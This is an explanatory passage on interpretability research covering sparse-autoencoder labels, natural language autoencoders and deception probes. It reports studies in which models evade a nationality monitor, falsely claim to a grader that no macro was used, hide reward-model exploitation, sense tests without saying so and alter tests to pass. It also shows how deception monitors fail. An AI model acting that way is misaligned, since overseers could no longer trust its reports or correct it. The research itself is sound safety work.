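The labels for the random models can still be correct. A random network processes the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one word, and the explainer can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing scores did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that their results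 do not mean SAEs fail to find real features in trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons of this kind should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers randomised BERT's parameters and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe still classified the sentences as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

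A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the salmon's apparent emotional responses and the weakest of the BERT results. It would not remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. To rule out such an effect, researchers have to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the model. This can take little compute, since they can randomise a single block or rotate the activations at one layer without retraining. With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/21$, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

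The most useful comparison for the bank would be with a version of the model that keeps the early layers but has a later block randomised. If the label "missed repayments" scored just as well on features from that version, the score would show that the activations contained information about repayments, but not that the model had learned to use it.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

A label may score low because the explainer wrote a bad label, or because the feature has no clear meaning to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool to help people tell these cases apart. For each feature, the tool shows labels from three different explainers, three scores for each label, and 20 texts on which the feature is active. Five texts come from each quarter of the feature's activation range, so people can see weak activations too.

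Three interpretability researchers used the tool on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each worked for about two hours and assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on these decisions sorted the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern in the texts) | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
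| Missed syntax (labels omit a pattern in the wording) | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context (labels omit a topic or tone) | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting (two features divide one concept arbitrarily) | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three sessions ended with about half the features well explained and most of the others noisy. Noisy features have no pattern for an explainer to find, so researchers would have to train a better SAE rather than use a better explainer.

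Researchers can easily miss splitting if they look at features one at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each feature's label seemed reasonable, but comparing the two features showed that the first was active on every "sta" word except "state".

To measure the benefit of human judgement, Kim and colleagues compared the experts with rules based mainly on the automatic scores, using 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features. The rules identified only 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. The tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous cases, so the rules might do better on a random sample.

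The totals in the table are much less reliable than the decisions made by hand. Kim and colleagues used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. These scores measure agreement with one author's judgement, which was made with help from a language model. The result is good evidence that features without a clear meaning can pass automatic scoring, but only a rough guide to how many such features there are.

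### How much better methods help

Automatic labels and the tests for them have both improved. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined input-based and output-based information, and the resulting labels for Gemma-2 features scored 6–10% higher on both tests than labels from the best single method. The best results on the output test were still only about 66% for features of the model's running sum of activations and 45–50% for features of its MLP blocks.

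Output-based labels can also help find texts that activate a feature. Neuronpedia lists a feature as dead if no text in its collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 and used their output-based labels to write up to 1,600 prompts for each. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from the running sum and 9.1% of those from MLP blocks. Because one activating prompt among so many was enough to count, the result is better evidence that these features were not dead than that their labels were right.

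Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no explainer, only the weights of the model and the SAE. They calculate which tokens tend to switch a feature on and which it promotes in the output. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if a few tokens dominate the list. For example, one feature's top tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

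A language model that judged the same features without knowing these results agreed closely with them (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then removed semantic features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the token each was supposed to promote. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same size. They used the text on which each feature was most active, so the effect of weaker activations may differ.

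This method covers only some features. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models counted as semantic. That share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. A feature that doesn't meet them may still have a meaning that no short list of words can express. It may also affect the output indirectly, for example by changing which earlier tokens a later attention head draws on.

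Better test data can show whether a label carries real information. Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, which made rules based on position almost useless. On these passages, Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the labels help predict activations, though even 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Chen also describes how to remove the cue that the marks give in fuzzing tests, but has not yet built such a test.

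Directories contain too many features for anyone to test every label carefully, but a circuit for one refusal may contain few enough for the bank's researchers to check each one. They could write files with missed repayments and a local address, and see whether the feature labelled "missed repayments" is active on them. If it is inactive on these files, its label is too broad, however high the label's score in the directory. They could also raise the feature's activation on a faultless file to see whether the model then refuses the loan.

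## Free-text descriptions of activations

Labels for single features come from a fixed list, so an explanation built from them cannot mention anything the list lacks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) avoids the list by training a language model to describe a whole activation in a few short passages of English. For the bank's model, such a description might read "loan file of a foreign applicant with late payments; the model is preparing a refusal because of the payments". The part about what the model is doing is much harder to check than the part about the file.

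### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both starting as copies of the language model under study. The activation verbaliser gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one word. It writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor takes only this description as input and outputs a vector. If the description contains enough information, the new vector will be close to the original.

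Let $h$ be the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's vector. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error.

Untrained copies do not work because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this starting point. In early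 experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gave 0.3–0.4, and full training gave 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. It does not mean that 70% of the description is true, because the formula compares vectors and never looks at what the sentences claim. Nor does it mean that the description covers 70% of the model's computation, since each NLA reads only one layer.

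### False details, truer themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, or invented details. In one case, the verbaliser quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt that contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim against the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about its theme, 28% of those about a named person or thing, and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

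Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise looking for repeated themes and giving little weight to any single detail. A repeated claim can still be false if the verbaliser makes the same mistake at every token, such as a wrong guess based on the genre of the text.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction.

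One possible reason is that the activation does not contain the details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general topic. Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of them, which is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A verbaliser that has learned to write specific-sounding prose can fill the gaps with guesses while barely lowering its score.

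### False statements that rebuild the activation

If reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones would have to abandon them or reconstruct activations poorly. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. They trained one NLA in the usual way and gave another a warm start on descriptions by Claude, which was instructed to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Another Claude model then judged whether each NLA's statements were true, giving partial credit for those that were partly true.

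| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Statements judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Statements judged true after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two NLAs had almost the same reconstruction score, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were still implausible. The normal NLA's score also rose while its share of true statements fell by almost two thirds. So neither a high score nor a rising one is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

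These results come from a small model and a small training set. The normal NLA was also far less truthful than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests where they knew what the activations should contain, and found that their descriptions became more informative during training. On one of these, a classification test, the score rose only from 83% to 86%. Such improvements are compatible with the results above, because a description can contain more of the facts a researcher is looking for and still be mostly false.

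A false description can still allow the reconstructor to rebuild an activation in at least two ways. First, a few true words in the description may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when instructed to make everything false, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the snippet reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may follow a pattern. If the verbaliser always writes "Portugal" when the text is about Latin America, the reconstructor can learn that "Portugal" means Latin America.

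Dingeto observed such private codes in small synthetic models, where the true content of every activation was known. All five runs with standard training produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on this wording much less, which suggests that it was a convention between the original reconstructor and the model that wrote the descriptions.

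There is less evidence of private codes in released NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. These tests would not reveal a code based on false content, because a reconstructor that decodes "Portugal" as Latin America would still do so after a faithful paraphrase.

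### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction criterion itself is the problem. Their example is a description with two clauses: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first clause to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second clause with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only insofar as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction can show that a description identifies the right activation, but not that it correctly describes the activation's role.

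The phrase "foreign applicant with late payments" in the bank's description may be enough to rebuild the activation. The score would then be no evidence that "because of the payments" is correct.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related prediction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment treated the NLA's own description of an activation as the true one and checked whether it gave a closer reconstruction of that activation than an alternative description did. It did in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with descriptions in which a single claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% interval for that second figure ran from 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance.

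A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, while changing one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether the claim was right.

The single-claim comparison used only 35 conversations. Its main assumption, that the original claims are true, is doubtful because NLA descriptions contain many false claims. There is no reason to expect altering a false claim to lower its score, so false originals would push the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld are mainly concerned with claims about what the model is doing, and for those their argument still rests on the logic of the criterion.

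### Rabbits, mice and Russian replies

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the reconstruction score as proof. In their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this eliminated "rabbit" and produced the intended rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense.

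The edit shows that this activation can influence the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence of a plan, because a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, which the researchers take as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but point out that the model may have responded to the vector as it would to a new instruction. The original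 behaviour was also fragile and hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

The best corroboration came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples. The NLA had no part in producing the training data, so checking it could have shown that the hypothesis was wrong.

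In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, but the graph does not test that interpretation.

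### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. A model sometimes mentions this suspicion in its written reasoning. To look for unmentioned suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and flagged the transcript if any of the NLA descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

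Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents itself as being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards a state associated with being tested, and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

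Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. On their view, the checks show that some state differs between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. The steering result is a little harder to explain this way, because the researchers obtained the steering vector by comparing two matched prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested, so format should have mattered less. Even so, the result shows only that the NLA can describe such a state when researchers add it.

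If an internal state separates tests from real use and changes the model's behaviour, researchers should be cautious about the test results whether or not the state is a belief. But they should not read much into the absence of descriptions that mention testing. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure showed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed.

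### Planted secrets

Šekrst and Geld's strongest practical objection is that NLAs would be most useful in the cases where independent checks are hardest to get. A researcher can look for faulty training data, but has no record of a real model's hidden goal to check against. Researchers can partly get around this by planting a secret in a model themselves.

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data that had implanted it. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The NLA's descriptions sometimes connected a particular odd behaviour to the scoring biases, which is close to the kind of explanation that Šekrst and Geld say reconstruction does not reward.

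Other experiments used models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalisers trained on the original models stated the word at 14–27% of positions across twelve such models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave the verbaliser the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and it recovered the word for most of the models. These results show that NLAs can reveal hidden content, but naming a word is easier than explaining what the model uses it for.

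They also bear on a common objection, text inversion, which is that a verbaliser may work out what text the model is reading and then comment on it, as any reader could. Copying the text cannot produce a word that never appears in it, though the verbaliser might make a good guess from the hints.

Text inversion is a particular problem for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested similar earlier methods against a simple alternative that reconstructed the input text from the activations and answered the question from that text. The alternative did equally well on half the tasks. The question can also act as a hint. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewording of the question changed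 the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having one model reconstruct the text without seeing the question and another answer from the reconstruction. This keeps the question from influencing the reconstruction, but the answer still depends on the text.

If the bank's researchers asked an oracle whether nationality had caused a refusal, it could detect that the applicant was foreign and produce a plausible account of discrimination, whether or not the model had used nationality.

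### Checking the claim that matters

Anthropic has also used NLAs in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the false line as a way to mislead it. The macro and the false statement are in the transcript, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA. The experiment with odd and even numbers shows that a different Claude model can respond to rewards without mentioning them, but it doesn't establish the motive in this case.

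In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Whatever method it comes from, a claim like this needs evidence that the internal state plays the role the researchers give it.

Šekrst and Geld suggest presenting the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. They also want the error rate on checkable claims reported as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest. To test a clause, researchers can edit it, as in the rhyme experiment. If the reconstruction does not change, the score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour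 changes as the clause predicts. In the bank example, they could change "late payments" to "payments always on time" in the description and see whether the model then approves the loan.

Dingeto proposes giving the model under study extra training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. Researchers can then use a separate probe to check what the verbaliser writes about those facts. In a small Pythia model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The bank would have to choose nationality in advance as a fact to keep readable, and the probe would still only show that the information was present in the activations.

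## When examples of deception or harm are mislabelled

The bank can check a nationality probe against the application forms, which record the correct nationality for every file, but there is no comparable record for deception. Anyone building a deception probe must first decide which of a model's statements were deceptive, and that depends on what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and false statements made without intent to mislead.

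A deception detector predicts when a model is deceiving strategically, ideally without needing evidence from its behaviour. It would be most useful for a model that behaved well in safety tests only so that it could act differently after release. Researchers test a detector on deceptive examples to see how many it misses, and on honest ones to see how often it raises a false alarm. If the examples are mislabelled, a detector may score well by detecting something other than deception.

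Smith and colleagues borrow a practical view of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of its goals, such as finding food or escaping. This is harder with language models because their goals are as uncertain as their beliefs. In a plain conversation, a model's only actions are further statements, so we have no other behaviour to check its statements against.

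### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception from complex deception, and only the complex kind is strategic. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, because it can deceive predators without any idea of what they think. A poker player's bluff is complex deception, because the player has to think about what the opponent believes and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. Many of the examples used to test detectors could be conditioned deception.

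They suggest a test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

One of their cases is a loan model much like the bank's. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which evaded the monitor.

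The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without any awareness of why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training environment was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question. One option would be to tell the model that the monitor now allows mentions of nationality and see whether the summaries change. The applicants are treated unfairly either way, but a detector for strategic deception should raise an alarm only if the model was concealing something.

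### The secret service agent

MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was completely secure, which contradicted the facts in the prompt, so MASK's labelling rule would count the reply as dishonest. But the reply also contained stage directions, including one in which the agent snaps to attention. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation, so it may have been playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone.

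They asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most of the models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, but the smaller Gemma 3 27B did not. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These questions may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the answers don't show what a model assumes while it is playing the role a prompt gives it.

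MASK can also label a misleading reply as honest. In one example, a church has a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model answers yes, but falsely reassures the visitor that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the model lied about what the staff know. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled it deceptive. The two methods often disagreed, and when Smith and colleagues read the transcripts, they frequently agreed with the language model's label. They add that this matters less for MASK's original purpose, which was to compare how often different models lie, because those differences would probably show up even with biased labels.

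### A model that has been told it is Qwen

In many experiments, researchers establish what a model believes in one conversation, then label it as lying if it contradicts that belief in another. This assumes that the belief is the same in both conversations. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen. It stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training).

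When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, telling the model to stop role-playing made it identify itself as Gemini again. The same instruction almost always worked on the characters in MASK. If Gemini had only been obeying its system prompt, the "pretend" version should have been just as persistent. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt appears to have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

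### What a recall of 90% can hide

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 examples labelled "deceptive". In 900 of them the model was playing a deceiver because the prompt told it to, and in 100 it was deceiving strategically. A detector catches 98% of the role-plays and 20% of the strategic cases. Its recall, the share of all the "deceptive" examples that it catches, is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.902.$$

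The detector has 90% recall, although it finds only one strategic case in five. Another detector might catch 89% of the role-plays and every strategic case. Its recall would be $0.9\times0.89+0.1\times1 = 0.901$, so the two would look about equally good, even though the second is far better at finding strategic cases.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. Separate scores for the two groups would reveal the problem, but researchers would need to know which 100 examples were strategic to calculate them. Smith and colleagues point out that conditioned and strategic deception may have little in common inside the model, so researchers also can't assume that a detector will do equally well on both.

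### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are worth pursuing but expect none to be enough.

Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, instead of deceptive intent, and label those statements lies. Such statements are easier to produce in an experiment, and a model that deceives strategically will usually have to make some. But the label still depends on what the model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may know they are wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a false statement.

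A second source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model does not write out its intent. A detector could get a perfect score just by recognising sentences about deceiving people, and it would fail on a model that did not write out its plans.

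Researchers could instead train a belief into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on invented documents that all treat some false claim as true, and then train the model to lie about that belief. They would still have to check that the model had come to believe the claim, which is no easier than checking any other belief. Asking won't help if the model has learned to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that also affect other behaviour. A model that has learned the user's gender may reveal this in the advice it gives, even if it denies knowing.

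*Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on seven types of model trained in this general way, with checks on what the models believe. It cautions that the checks provide only probabilistic evidence, so some lie labels may be wrong and even a perfect detector might not score 100%. Suppose a tenth of the examples labelled as lies are honest and all the honest labels are correct. A perfect detector would flag 90% of the examples labelled as lies and none of those labelled honest, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. A detector that had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes would score 100%.

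Studying deception in realistic settings would give researchers more evidence, because a model that uses tools takes actions that can contradict its statements. A coding agent might report that it had fixed a program when it had only altered the tests. But these settings also allow more explanations for the same behaviour. The agent may have a trained habit of producing whatever passes the tests, with no intention of deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues also thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in such settings.

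The last workaround is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test whether this has worked without some examples of strategic deception, though they do not claim that it will fail. A developer would want evidence that the detector works on such cases before halting a deployment because of its alarm.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players play a game in which lying helps, and one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving useful information. The games need careful design. In the party game Werewolf, for instance, the werewolves do most of the lying, so a detector could help its owner just by recognising who is a werewolf.

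### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe. They paired simple factual statements with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations which prompt it had received. The researchers supplied the statements, so the training examples contain no lies that the model generated on its own.

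The probe nevertheless did well on more elaborate scenarios, such as one in which a model trades on inside information and hides this from its manager. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smith and colleagues question these labels too, because the model in the insider-trading scenario plays Alpha, a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and may not think it is deceiving anybody real.

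Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance in tests, and 0.374 on one part of MASK. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

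In one false alarm, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many innocent pieces of fiction.

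Their solution is to match the probe to the type of deception. A probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697, and using the best-matching probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but they picked these matches after seeing the results. In a fairer test, on artificial data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matched probe beat the original on 12 of 16 types. But they produced that data by instructing the model to deceive, so the test cannot show whether the probes detect deception when the model has not been instructed to deceive.

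New probes were trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, and nine of ten scored at least 0.993. The activations therefore contain something that separates the examples labelled deceptive from those labelled honest. A probe will learn this difference whether or not the labels describe it correctly.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the ambiguity with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one, and nothing in its training data can determine which. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so

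$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

For a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, such a probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the truth and 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, it scored 1.000. That probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have detected a copy of the value in the prompt. The result still shows that a score far below chance does not mean that the truth has disappeared from the activations.

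Much the same ambiguity affects the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained. In every training example labelled deceptive, the system prompt asked for deception, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether the probe learned to recognise an intention to deceive or an instruction to play a deceiver.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, defends probes by attributing their failures to narrow training data. After training on more varied styles of text, probes for two Gemma 3 models had average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. This is good evidence that the probes can still work when the wording changes, but it doesn't show whether they would work when a model deceives to pursue its own goal rather than to follow an instruction.

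A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many lies, because in practice its false alarms have to be limited. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that its chosen detector caught 38% of lies when allowed to flag 1% of honest answers, and 73% when allowed to flag 10%. The threshold that will meet such a limit is hard to choose in advance. One that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests flagged 7% of the honest answers in the lie-detection datasets.

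### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider variety of lies. It contains lies and honest answers from four open models in seven settings. It uses the first workaround and defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which argues that probes are effective, describes how two of the settings work. In one, researchers fine-tuned the models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. Smith and colleagues use a very similar model, trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, as an example of a conditioned response. In the other setting, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive. *Telling FIBS* uses 1,510 examples from this setting, and 1,011 of them contain an instruction to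 deceive.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) followed up with tests in four other settings. They trained probes on simpler examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of their basic linear probe at an early layer (a fifth of the way through the model) and a deeper one (two thirds).

| Setting | What counts as a lie | Early layer | Deeper layer |
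|---|---|---|---|
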